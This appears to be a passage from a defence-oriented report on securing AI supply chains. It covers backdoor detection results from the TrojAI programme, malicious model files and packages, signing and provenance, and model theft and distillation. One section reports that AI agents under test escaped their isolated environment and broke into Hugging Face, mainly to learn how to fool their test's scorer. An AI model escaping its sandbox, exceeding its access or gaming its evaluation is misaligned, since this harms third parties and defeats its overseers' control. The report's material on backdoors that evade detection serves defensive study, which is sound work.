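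Searching for a trigger in text requires a different method than in images, because a word can't be changed in small steps the way a pixel's brightness can. Some scanners start with a weighted blend of every word in the vocabulary and gradually narrow it to a single word. For large language models, the Purdue team looked for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence will usually complete it when given the first word, so the scanner tries each word in the vocabulary as the first word.

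Trigger inversion works best when the trigger is small and consistent. It works less well on triggers that resemble normal content, and when several triggers lead to the same wrong answer. One of the TrojAI teams designed a way of training backdoors, called GRASP, that defeats trigger inversion. The team wanted to learn why inversion works, but an attacker could train backdoors the same way.

Clean models can also look tampered with, because they learn shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass. A patch can exploit these "natural trojans" just as it exploits a planted backdoor. In clean object detectors, patches could succeed more than 50% of the time. The triggers that ODSCAN recovered from tampered detectors often succeeded only 50% to 70% of the time, so success rate alone could not distinguish clean detectors from tampered ones. ODSCAN also had to compare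 the model's confidence in each wrong answer.

### Results from round to round

The table gives the best AUC the teams reported for each method in the final report's technical chapters. A dash means those chapters give no figure.

| Round | Task | Models | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 to Feb 2021 (four rounds) | image classification | 5,759 | – | 0.91–0.93 |
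| March and April 2021 | positive or negative text | 3,672 | – | 0.94–0.95 |
| May 2021 to Jan 2022 (three rounds) | finding names, answering questions, mixed language tasks | 2,850 | 0.77 (last round only) | 0.92 |
| Aug 2022 | object detection | 432 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Sept 2022 | image classification | 720 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Dec 2022 | malicious PDF files | 360 | 0.99 | – |
| Feb 2023 | object detection | 486 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
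| July and Aug 2023 | maze-steering agents | 1,528 | 0.95–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Aug 2023 | answering questions | 360 | 0.97 | – |
| Nov 2023 | malicious Android apps | 360 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Feb 2024 | malicious network traffic | 144 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | large language models | 24 | – | 1.00 |

The results show no steady trend, partly because IARPA kept changing the task and meant each round to be harder than the last. Success on one task was a poor guide to success on the next, and Reese and colleagues note that moving a method to a new domain took significant work. The two object-detection rounds are the most relevant to aircraft. The first used two model designs and one dataset, and both methods did well. The second had more variety, and the score for weight analysis fell from 0.96 to 0.75. One version that had scored 0.96 in the first round did barely better than chance in the second.

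The perfect score on large language models is less impressive than it looks, partly because the hidden test set held only 12 models. If six were clean and the detector flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39%, since (1 − 0.39)^6 ≈ 0.05. The testers had also made the backdoors too easy to find. A model trained with the trigger phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase whenever "mercury" appeared. A later round used a subtler backdoor, in which the model answered the question correctly and then moved on to an advertisement for an invented product. Despite the perfect score, Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security challenge.

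### Removing a backdoor

A buyer might prefer to repair a suspect model rather than discard it. IARPA scored repairs by their "fidelity":

fidelity = (A₀ − A₁)/A₀ × C₁/C₀

Here A₀ and A₁ are the attack success rates before and after the repair, and C₀ and C₁ are the model's scores on ordinary tasks before and after it. A perfect repair scores 1. In a round on language models in late 2024, the best of seven entries scored 0.52. Even if that repair did not reduce the model's ability at all, the backdoor would still work 48% as often as before. An entry with the name of NIST's sample code came third with 0.45. After repair by two of the entries, the models scored only about 25% on a standard four-option multiple-choice exam, the same as guessing.

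Repairs worked better on smaller models when a scanner had already recovered the trigger. In one set of experiments on text classifiers, the Purdue team used its reconstructed triggers to cut the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%. But nobody can be certain that a repaired model is clean, and repairing a model that never had a backdoor usually makes it somewhat less accurate. Retraining from a trusted starting point is probably better than repair for a detector with 50 million weights, but it would be far more expensive for the depot's language model.

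### What an alarm means in acceptance testing

Reese and colleagues call false positives a major issue throughout the programme, and they matter even more to a buyer. Suppose a detector catches 90% of tampered models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor. Out of 100,000 models, 100 have a backdoor and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean models. The share of alarms that are right is

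90 / (90 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8%.

In a TrojAI round, where about half the models have backdoors, the same detector would be right in 95% of its alarms.

Results from an early leaderboard show the same effect. *Cassandra* (2020), a paper on a detector entered in a trial round, reports that the detector caught 96% of the tampered models and that 99% of the models it flagged had been tampered with. If half the models in that round had been tampered with, the detector wrongly flagged about 1% of the clean ones. At the same detection and false-alarm rates, if only 1 model in 1,000 had been tampered with, only about 9% of the flagged models would be tampered ones.

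The rate of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, and nobody knows the real one. When researchers ran TrojAI detectors on models from public repositories, they found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems. This suggests that backdoors in these systems are rare, though the detectors could have missed well-hidden ones.

Rejecting every model that an acceptance test flags would therefore mostly penalise honest suppliers. At the rates above, a programme office that receives 20 models over several years has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm and only a 2% chance that any of the models has been tampered with. After a few false alarms, its engineers may well start ignoring the alarms. A pass lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500, but only if the detector does as well against a real attacker as it did in the tests.

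A better rule is to treat an alarm as a reason for further checks. If a second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 24% of the models that both flagged would have backdoors, but the two would jointly flag only 81% of tampered models. It is also doubtful that their mistakes would be independent, because an unusual but innocent model might set off both. One TrojAI team suggested screening models with weight analysis, which takes little computation, and then using trigger inversion to confirm the result.

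Trigger inversion also gives engineers a patch they can test on new pictures. If the patch makes the model miss trucks, the office has good reason to send the model back, whether someone planted the weakness or it arose by accident.

Better detectors would help, but buyers would struggle to verify that they were good enough. If 1 in 1,000 models had been tampered with, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half the alarms to be right. To show this with 95% confidence, a tester would need to run the detector on roughly 3,300 clean models without a false alarm. TrojAI produced only 918 object detectors, about half of them with backdoors.

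Besides using a scanner, Reese and colleagues recommend having a dedicated red team (specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses) or a certification body test models before they enter critical systems. They also advise buyers to vet their data sources, check where models came from, filter inputs while the model is running and watch for unusual behaviour.

### Backdoors the testers didn't build

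The detection rates above are for backdoors that the testers designed. They chose the triggers and set aside models that were not accurate enough. They left out backdoors in a model's architecture, reasoning that a buyer can compare the design with published ones. They also did not try text triggers that change the style of a whole passage, the equivalent of a colour filter on an image. An intelligence service does not have to keep to these limits, so the rates may not hold for its backdoors.

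NIST released its practice models to the public and several teams released their detectors, so a capable attacker, unlike the testers, can also keep revising a backdoor until the known detectors miss it. The programme is better at showing that a detection method doesn't work than that it does. If a detector misses a backdoor triggered by a coloured polygon, a buyer has no reason to trust it to find one that is more carefully hidden.

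### From deceptive inputs to battlefield tests

DoD's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) set up the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme to address evasion attacks, which do not require tampering with the model. At the launch, DARPA (2019) said that existing defences protected only against specific, predefined attacks. GARD aimed to find defences against broad categories of attack.

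GARD's most lasting products may be its testing tools. DARPA's programme summary, *GARD*, lists a set of images for studying how printed patches affect object detectors, and a collection of deliberately simple defences for researchers to practise breaking. Another tool, Armory, is a virtual testbed that lets researchers alter a scenario and see whether a defence still works against a range of attacks (DARPA, 2021). In April 2020 Intel, which led one of the teams with Georgia Tech, described its part as a four-year effort (I-Connect007, *Intel Joins GA Tech in Darpa Program to Mitigate Machine Learning Attacks*, 2020), so that part would have been due to end in 2024. DARPA had passed new defences from GARD to DoD's AI office by March 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

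Tests on TrojAI's isolated computers or in a virtual testbed cannot show whether an attack would work on a moving vehicle with several sensors. On 29 January 2025, DARPA announced a programme to test this, called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) (Sherman, 2025, *DARPA aims to develop new framework for operational testing of AI-enabled systems*). SABER is to assemble a red team that attacks autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft which could enter service within one to three years. DARPA's official programme description, *SABER*, calls the operational security risks of battlefield AI "largely unknown" because nobody has practically demonstrated the known attacks in operational settings.

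The planned tests would be harder for the attacker than most of the experiments with printed patches. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) covers a ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. The red team must consider how an attack affects multiple sensors, so a pattern visible only to the colour camera may not be enough. The team will also receive different amounts of information about the systems, which should show how much an attacker gains from, for example, a stolen copy of the model.

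DARPA wants the red team to combine attacks on the model with conventional hacking. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, said researchers have not fully explored how an adversary could combine such methods to cause real harm on the battlefield. In February 2026, a year after the announcement, DARPA awarded BAE Systems $3.9 million to develop attack techniques and tools for the assessments, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026).

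## Reported compromises of AI software, and the checks that would catch them

Most public reports of attacks on AI software describe conventional hacking. In the five cases below, the intruders tampered with the files and packages around a model or broke into the company that hosted it. None of the reports describes a backdoor in a model's weights, and none of the cases involved a model in service on an aircraft or with armed forces. The lack of such reports is weak evidence that no such case has happened, because a defence ministry that found a tampered model would have good reasons not to disclose it.

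### Malicious model files

Many developers save models in Python's pickle format. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and those instructions can call almost any function on the computer. Loading a stranger's pickle file therefore amounts to running the stranger's program. In early 2024 researchers found more than 100 models on Hugging Face that exploited this, as Smith and Ingram recount, and more were still turning up a year later. Anyone who loaded one was at risk, even if the model worked properly.

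Popularity is not a reliable sign that an upload is safe. Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found* describes a Hugging Face page that posed as an OpenAI project called "Privacy Filter" and delivered credential-stealing malware. The page appeared among the site's trending uploads.

### Altered packages

AI developers also depend on packages, ready-made software that Python programmers mostly download from the Python Package Index (PyPI). In late 2022 an attacker uploaded a package called torchtriton to PyPI. The test version of the PyTorch training library needed a component with the same name, which PyTorch's developers kept in their own index. According to Smith and Ingram, the standard installer gave priority to PyPI, so users received the attacker's copy. It collected user names, system settings and files from the user's home directory and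 sent them to the attacker.

The next case is closer to aircraft work because it involves Ultralytics, a library programmers use to train and run object detectors. In December 2024 an attacker published four altered versions of it. Schneier's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* describes code in the first that downloaded a program for mining cryptocurrency on the victim's computer. The first version was available for about 12 hours, the second for one hour and the third for about eight, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024). Schneier reports almost 60 million downloads, but that figure covers the library as a whole and is a poor guide to the number of victims.

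Gooding (2024) reports in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* that users spotted the problem. One noticed that the package didn't match the project's public source code, and another complained that processor use was spiking to 100%. If the attacker had changed how the library draws boxes around vehicles instead of mining cryptocurrency, processor use would not have spiked.

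In March 2026 attackers altered LiteLLM, a package that lets a program send requests to language models from different suppliers. They had obtained a token for publishing new versions through a compromise involving Trivy, a security scanner. Willison (2026) explains in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that one of the two altered versions stole credentials as soon as someone installed it, while the other did so only once a program loaded the package.

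PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads in that time. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the number of victims was probably much lower. A similar attack on a package from the communications company Telnyx lasted 3 hours 42 minutes.

A bug exposed the LiteLLM malware. It kept starting copies of itself until it crashed a machine at FutureSearch, whose researchers then investigated, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*. The attackers responded by flooding the public bug report with spam and using a maintainer's stolen account to close it. These exposure times of a few hours come from attacks conspicuous enough to be noticed. A quieter attack might last for months and never appear in the statistics.

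### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The surveillance aircraft's engineers downloaded their starting model from this kind of public host. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and its checks on its published software found no problems. When it published the disclosure on 16 July, it was still working out whether the agents had reached any customer data.

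Hugging Face caught the intrusion with a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. OpenAI took longer to notice the attack, which peaked between 11 and 13 July. It did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research analysed the agents' records and counted about 1,200 agents exchanging 70,000 messages, with about 700 joining the attack. The agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

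Early accounts of the breach need some caution because the two companies first gave materially different descriptions of how the agents got in, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI later disclosed the agents' limited use of four accounts on outside services.

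During the investigation, Hugging Face first tried to analyse its logs with commercial language models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. It switched to a model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. A defence contractor's incident-response team would want such a model ready before an incident.

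The breached company itself reported that nobody had tampered with public models. An engineer who had recorded the hash of a downloaded model in June could have checked the file against it in July without relying on the company's report.

### Hashes, signatures and lock files

A cryptographic hash is a short number calculated from a file. SHA-256, a common type, always produces 256 bits, and changing a single weight in a model file produces a completely different hash. Finding another file with the same hash would take around 2^256 attempts, which no computer could complete. To check a file, an engineer calculates its hash again and compares it with the recorded one. If they match, the file has not changed since someone recorded the hash.

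The recorded hash must come from somewhere the attacker can't alter. If it sits on the same web page as the download, an attacker who replaces the file can replace the hash too. A digital signature avoids this problem. The signer has a secret private key and a public key that anyone can have. The signer's computer calculates the file's hash and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. The recipient's computer then calculates the hash of the file it received and uses the public key to check that the signature matches that hash.

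A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this file, but not that the signer was honest or that the key was still under its owner's control. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, CISA and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends signing datasets as well as software. It also recommends that whoever revises a dataset sign the revision, so that each change can be traced to a signer, and that signatures use methods a future quantum computer could not break.

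For packages, programmers can use a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of everything the project installs. A lock file written before the attack would have made the installer reject the altered LiteLLM, but many users did not have one. PyPI estimates that people and machines install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, which would be about 258,000 installs during the 152-minute attack. The altered versions were downloaded 119,000 times, or 46% of that total, so PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installs fetched the latest version. This is a rough estimate for one package, but it is based on downloads rather than users' own reports.

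PyPI also recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore any version younger than a set age, such as three days. Three days is several times longer than any of the exposure times above. But if every user waited, fewer victims would notice a crash or a busy processor, and detection would depend on the researchers who scan new uploads. A cooldown can also delay an urgent security fix unless the programme makes exceptions. An aircraft programme that updates its training software twice a year could easily wait a month and exempt urgent fixes.

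### File formats that cannot run code

The simplest defence against malicious model files is a format that holds only data. A file in the widely used safetensors format begins with a list of the name, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest is numbers. The loading program copies these numbers into memory without running any code from the file. Some libraries can also load older formats in a "weights only" mode that blocks calls to outside functions.

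Opinions differ on how practical it is to switch to safer formats. Smith and Ingram wrote in 2025 that there were few alternative formats and that developers cared more about performance than security. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), co-signed by the NSA and agencies from six other countries and updated in March 2026, says that safer formats rarely have significant downsides. The guidance is more convincing for the aircraft's detector, because the detector's weights are just arrays of numbers. Models that include custom code are harder to convert.

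According to Smith and Ingram, the Keras library added a safe mode after version 2.12 but, for compatibility, still handles files from earlier versions with the old, vulnerable code. An attacker can therefore bypass the safe mode by supplying a file in the older format. A programme can prevent this by accepting only the format it has chosen.

Scanning files for malicious code is a weaker alternative. The Australian guidance cites 2025 research in which malicious model files continued to reach popular sharing sites without triggering the sites' security checks. The guidance gives no miss rate for the scanners and warns that the effectiveness of such tools can be hard to verify. Buyers therefore have even less evidence for judging scanners than for judging backdoor detectors, which have TrojAI scores.

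A safe format ensures only that opening the file doesn't run a program. An attacker can still hide pieces of malware among the weights for another program to extract later. A safe format also doesn't keep out backdoors, which need no malicious code.

### Provenance records for software

Open-source projects often publish packages through a build service, which fetches the source code, builds the package and uploads it. Under what PyPI calls Trusted Publishing, the service proves which project it is working for and receives a short-lived credential. It can also sign an attestation, a publicly logged statement that links the package's hash to the project and the procedure that built it.

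Ultralytics used this system, but it could expose only some of the altered versions released in the attack. The first two had valid attestations because the attacker had tampered with the build service's cache, a store of files it reuses between builds, so the project's own procedure built and signed the malicious package. The attacker published the last two directly, using an old token that nobody had cancelled. Those versions had no attestations and no corresponding activity in the source code.

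Gooding's *PyPI on Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack* (2024) reports that Ultralytics claimed the attack had bypassed provenance signing, and that PyPI rejected this claim. PyPI's position is more convincing. The provenance records (attestations) correctly showed where the first two packages came from, and the absence of records exposed the other two. Investigators therefore knew at once that the first two had come through the build service and could look there for the tampering. But PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) acknowledges that the records would stop such attacks only once installers started checking them. In December 2024, the usual install command would have delivered the package with or without an attestation.

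### Provenance records for training data

The NSA's guidance applies the same idea to training data. It recommends an append-only ledger, to which people can add entries but from which they can't remove them. One way to build such a ledger is to include the hash of the previous entry in each new one:

h₅ = H(h₄, entry 5)

where H is the hash function. If someone alters entry 3, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 4, and correcting entry 4 breaks entry 5. An intruder would have to rewrite everything from entry 3 onwards. Signatures on the entries, or a copy of the latest hash in a safe place, would expose the rewriting.

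The programme inspects and signs each dataset when it arrives. It saves each permanent change, such as a cropped image, as a new entry and leaves the original unchanged. Before each training run, software checks the database's certificate. The NSA advises stopping the run and auditing the whole database if the check fails.

Data from the web is harder to protect, and hashes help against only some attacks. Some public image datasets are lists of web addresses for images hosted on other people's sites. When a site's domain registration lapses, anyone can buy the domain and put different images at the old addresses. The NSA says control of enough images for effective poisoning often costs about $1,000, and in one case as little as $60. Hashes work well against this attack. The curator publishes a hash of each original image, and users discard any download that doesn't match.

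A hash check won't detect malicious text that an attacker adds to a Wikipedia page shortly before one of the site's twice-monthly snapshots, because the hash is computed from a snapshot that already contains the edit. To counter this, the NSA suggests randomising the order of snapshots or freezing edits long enough for people to review them. Text from the open web has no trusted original to hash, but developers can require an item to appear on many separate sites before they accept it. The NSA recommends that organisations not use such data if they lack the resources to check it.

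According to the Australian guidance, adversaries are already poisoning training data, but its short case study names no victim or attacker. The prices the NSA gives come from research into how cheaply someone could poison such data.

### Bills of materials

For the aircraft's detector, an AI bill of materials would list the labelled dataset, the base model and every package used in training, with versions and hashes. After news of the Ultralytics attack, a programme with such a list could have searched it for the four affected versions in a few minutes. Without one, engineers would have had to examine each machine, including those at the prime contractor and the cloud host. Packages also install other packages they depend on, so a team could have been using LiteLLM without choosing it.

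A bill of materials is only as accurate as the information the supplier provides. It can help buyers find known problems, but it can't reveal that a listed item is malicious. The Australian guidance tells buyers to require one for AI systems as well as the ordinary software one, though it describes the AI-specific formats as still emerging. A Department of Defense software glossary lists the term "Machine Learning Bill of Materials" but doesn't require anyone to supply one.

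### Isolated build systems

Engineers can also train the model and assemble its software on machines with no internet connection. New packages and datasets first go to a separate quarantine system for scanning and testing. Those that pass move to an internal store, and the training machines install only from there. A fake package like torchtriton would have had no effect, because the installer would never have contacted PyPI. If malicious code did get through, it could still have altered the model, but it could not have sent credentials out or downloaded a mining program.

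Isolation can fail without anyone noticing. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be in an isolated environment, and Forlini reports that the company's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. A programme that depends on isolation should have someone try to break out of the isolated environment and watch for unexpected connections.

A further check is to build the same product twice. In a reproducible build, two teams start from the same components and instructions, and their finished files should have the same hash. If only one team's machines have been tampered with, the hashes will differ. This is harder for AI models than for ordinary software because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order on each run, and the order affects rounding. On a typical computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Over millions of training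 steps, such differences produce different weights. Engineers can force a fixed order, though this slows training somewhat, and both teams will probably also need identical hardware and software.

### Matching the measures to the cases

The table shows whether each measure would have protected a careful user, assuming that users with a lock file had recorded a clean version before the attack.

| Case | Lock file or recorded hash | Weights-only model files | Provenance check at installation | Isolated machines with an internal store |
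|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious model files on Hugging Face | no, if the file was malicious from the start | yes | no, an attacker can sign their own file | limits the damage |
| torchtriton, 2022 | yes | no | no, PyPI had no attestations yet | yes |
| Ultralytics, first two versions | yes | no | no, the attestations were valid | limits the damage |
| Ultralytics, last two versions | yes | no | yes, the attestations were missing | limits the damage |
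| LiteLLM, 2026 | yes | no | no, the project adopted Trusted Publishing afterwards | stops the credentials getting out |
| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | lets users check their own models | no | no | OpenAI's isolation failed |

Lock files work best against these incidents and are among the cheapest measures. Their advantage depends on the first version being clean, and a programme can't assume that about a base model from an unknown maker. A bill of materials would not have prevented any of these incidents, but it would have made the clean-up faster in most of them.

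### A signed chain for the surveillance aircraft

Suppose the surveillance-aircraft programme adopts all of these measures. Its signed chain might look like this:

1. The manager of the image archive signs each batch of footage when it arrives.
2. The labelling subcontractor checks that signature, adds the labels and signs the result, recording which worker labelled each image.
3. The prime contractor's engineers record the hash of the downloaded base model. After training, they sign a record with the hashes of the images, labels, base model, code and finished weights, along with the random numbers used.
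4. The engineer who compresses the model signs a record containing the hashes of the 200-megabyte original and the 50-megabyte result.
5. The programme office tests the compressed model, then signs the complete bundle of weights, scripts and configuration files.
6. The onboard computer checks the office's signature before it loads the bundle.

An auditor can check the chain by confirming that the hash of each step's output equals the hash of the next step's input. If someone swaps a file between two steps, the hashes won't match. The signature in step 5 covers the whole bundle because the attack by Arif and colleagues changed only the scripts and configuration files.

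The check on the aircraft offers little protection if someone can alter the program that performs it. Verified boot, which the Australian guidance recommends for AI hardware generally, protects that program. A chip in the onboard computer contains a public key that nobody can change. When the computer starts, the chip checks the signature on the first small piece of software, which checks the operating system, which checks the program that loads the model. If any check fails, the computer doesn't load the next piece. Checking the model itself adds negligible delay. A processor that hashes 200 megabytes a second needs a quarter of a second for a 50-megabyte file.

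An old model still has a valid signature, so a technician could load last year's version with a known flaw. The aircraft's computer can prevent this by storing the lowest version number it will accept. Anyone who steals the programme office's private signing key can sign anything, and the office would then have to replace the trusted key on every aircraft, including those deployed abroad with poor communications. Keeping the private key in a dedicated device with no network connection, and requiring two people to use it, makes theft less likely.

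### What happens if the data was bad before anyone signed it

Suppose a dishonest worker at the labelling firm puts false labels on 100 of the 100,000 images. The firm signs the batch without noticing. The prime contractor confirms the firm's signature and trains on the images and labels it received. Compression, testing and loading all go as planned, and every hash matches. The aircraft takes off with a poisoned model, and nothing in the records shows a problem. The Australian guidance notes that verification covers integrity against the source but not changes made before publication.

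Once someone discovers the problem, the programme can use the records to identify the worker, the other images that worker labelled, every model trained on those images and every aircraft carrying one of those models. Without the records, it might have to discard the whole dataset. The records may also deter a worker who knows that each label has a name attached.

Both sets of guidance suggest ways to limit poisoning itself, but experiments weaken the case for some of them. The NSA said in May 2025 that added clean data can "outnumber" poisoned examples if there are few of them, but experiments by Souly and colleagues later that year cast doubt on this. The Australian guidance recommends compressing or fine-tuning a model to disrupt hidden tampering, but the backdoors in Boisvert and colleagues' experiments survived fine-tuning, and compression can itself trigger malicious behaviour.

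The NSA's monitoring advice is also of limited use here. It suggests that a slow decline in a model's performance probably reflects natural changes in the data, while an abrupt one more likely indicates an attack. But "boiling frog" attacks are deliberately slow, and a backdoor causes no decline until its trigger appears.

Training several models on different parts of the data is more promising. The programme could divide the images between two labelling firms and train one detector on each half. If only one firm had a dishonest worker, the two detectors should disagree about a truck with the trigger pattern. But they would agree on ordinary trucks, so acceptance tests would probably miss the tampering, and both detectors would have to run on the aircraft during missions. That would roughly double the computing load, and the programme would have to decide what operators see when the detectors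 disagree.

The NSA also urges buyers to consider requiring suppliers of datasets and models to provide a formal certificate that their systems are free from *known* compromised data. The labelling firm in this example could sign that certificate in good faith, since only the dishonest worker at the firm knows about the 100 images.

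## Theft of models: experiments, cases and protections

Signatures and hashes can reveal changes to a model, but they don't reveal theft, because copying a model leaves the original unchanged. A thief might break into the developer's network, work for the developer, copy the model through its answers, or extract it from the hardware that runs it. The public evidence for these routes is uneven. Courts have examined an insider case in detail, and AI companies have described large-scale copying through answers. Theft by measuring hardware has mostly been studied in laboratories, and there is little public evidence of intruders stealing weights.

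### Leaks and break-ins

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the US research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with 32 experts to examine how attackers could steal the most capable language models. It lists 38 methods, from password guessing to armed break-ins. It also notes that at least one leading model had already leaked irretrievably, Meta's LLaMA in March 2023, and arguably a second, from the French company Mistral, in January 2024.

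The LLaMA and Mistral leaks both followed authorised sharing rather than a break-in. Meta had given LLaMA to approved researchers, and someone posted the files online about a week later. Mistral's chief executive blamed its leak on an employee of a customer with early access. In an aircraft programme, the equivalent would be a leak from a subcontractor or test site that had received the weights legitimately.

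The evidence that break-ins threaten models therefore comes mostly from thefts of other things. RAND's examples include Operation Aurora, in which attackers used targeted phishing to steal trade secrets from Google and other US companies. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, started on an employee's personal computer, through a flaw in a media program that its maker had fixed more than two years earlier. An attacker who can steal source code this way can probably steal a model's weights too, unless the file is too large.

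RAND argues that known cases understate the threat. Many of its national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check it. RAND's experts scored each attack method against an average technology company with basic security, so the scores probably overstate how easily an attacker could steal a model from a well-defended contractor.

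### An insider at Google

According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Google software engineer Linwei Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and began founding his own company in China. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors also said an intern used Ding's identification card to make it look as though Ding was at the office while he was in China.

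In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. His lawyers had argued that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret (Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026)). In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that he knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but let the theft convictions stand (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)).

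The judge seems to have found the theft both determined and clumsy. In his August ruling, he called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At sentencing on 1 September, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort" to steal Google's property. Ding received one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release (NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

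This is the best-documented theft in this section because both sides tested the evidence at an 11-day trial. However, Ding took no model weights. The stolen documents described Google's chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The case shows that an employee of a very large technology company could move confidential files out for months. Two thousand pages would probably fit in a few hundred megabytes, so a 50-megabyte detector would have been no harder to move, although a large language model would have been.

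Know-how is harder to contain than files, because an employee can pass some of it on in a short conversation and a visitor can pick it up from a screen. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better.

### Copying a model through its answers

An outsider who can only ask questions can sometimes recover actual weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this to commercial models from OpenAI. A language model chooses each token by giving a score to every token in its vocabulary. Its last layer calculates the scores as

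z = W·h

where h is a list of d numbers from the earlier layers, W is a table of weights with v rows and d columns, and v is the size of the vocabulary. Since v is much larger than d, the v scores cannot vary freely. However many questions the attacker asks, the lists of scores all lie in a space with only d dimensions. The attack uses this as follows:

1. Send more than d different prompts and record the full list of scores for each.
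2. Put the lists side by side in a matrix.
3. Calculate the matrix's singular values. About d of them will be large and the rest close to zero, so counting the large ones reveals d.
4. Use the same calculation to recover W, except for an unknown d-by-d matrix that mixes its columns.

OpenAI's service returned probabilities for only the top few tokens, but it let customers raise the score of any token, so the researchers could bring each token into the top few in turn. For under $20, they recovered the last layers of two small models, ada and babbage, and found that d was 1,024 and 2,048 respectively. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a larger model, would cost under $2,000.

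The attack steals actual parameters, but only those in the last layer. In a 70-billion-weight model with a vocabulary of 128,000 and a hidden dimension d of 8,192, that layer would hold about 1.05 billion weights, or 1.5% of the total. OpenAI and Google changed their services afterwards to make the attack harder.

Distillation has become the more serious complaint. The copier trains a separate model on the original's answers, without recovering its weights. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the US company Anthropic accuses three Chinese firms of doing this to its Claude models. It attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek, through a total of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

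Those figures come to roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy honest customer could easily exceed. A limit on each account, which RAND recommends, would therefore do little to stop such a campaign. Anthropic says that one reselling service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated requests. A single prompt usually looked harmless, and the pattern became visible only when Anthropic compared thousands of similar prompts across many accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

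Anthropic bases its accusations on internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. Its post describes this evidence but doesn't include the underlying records. Anthropic competes with the accused firms and used the post to argue for export controls on chips. None of the three firms had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the story.

The NSA, the FBI and CISA supported the accusation in their advisory of 8 September 2026. They named the same three firms, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and said which US systems each had copied and why (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the agencies described the activity as "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies also accused the companies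 of buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. The firms did not immediately respond to reporters.

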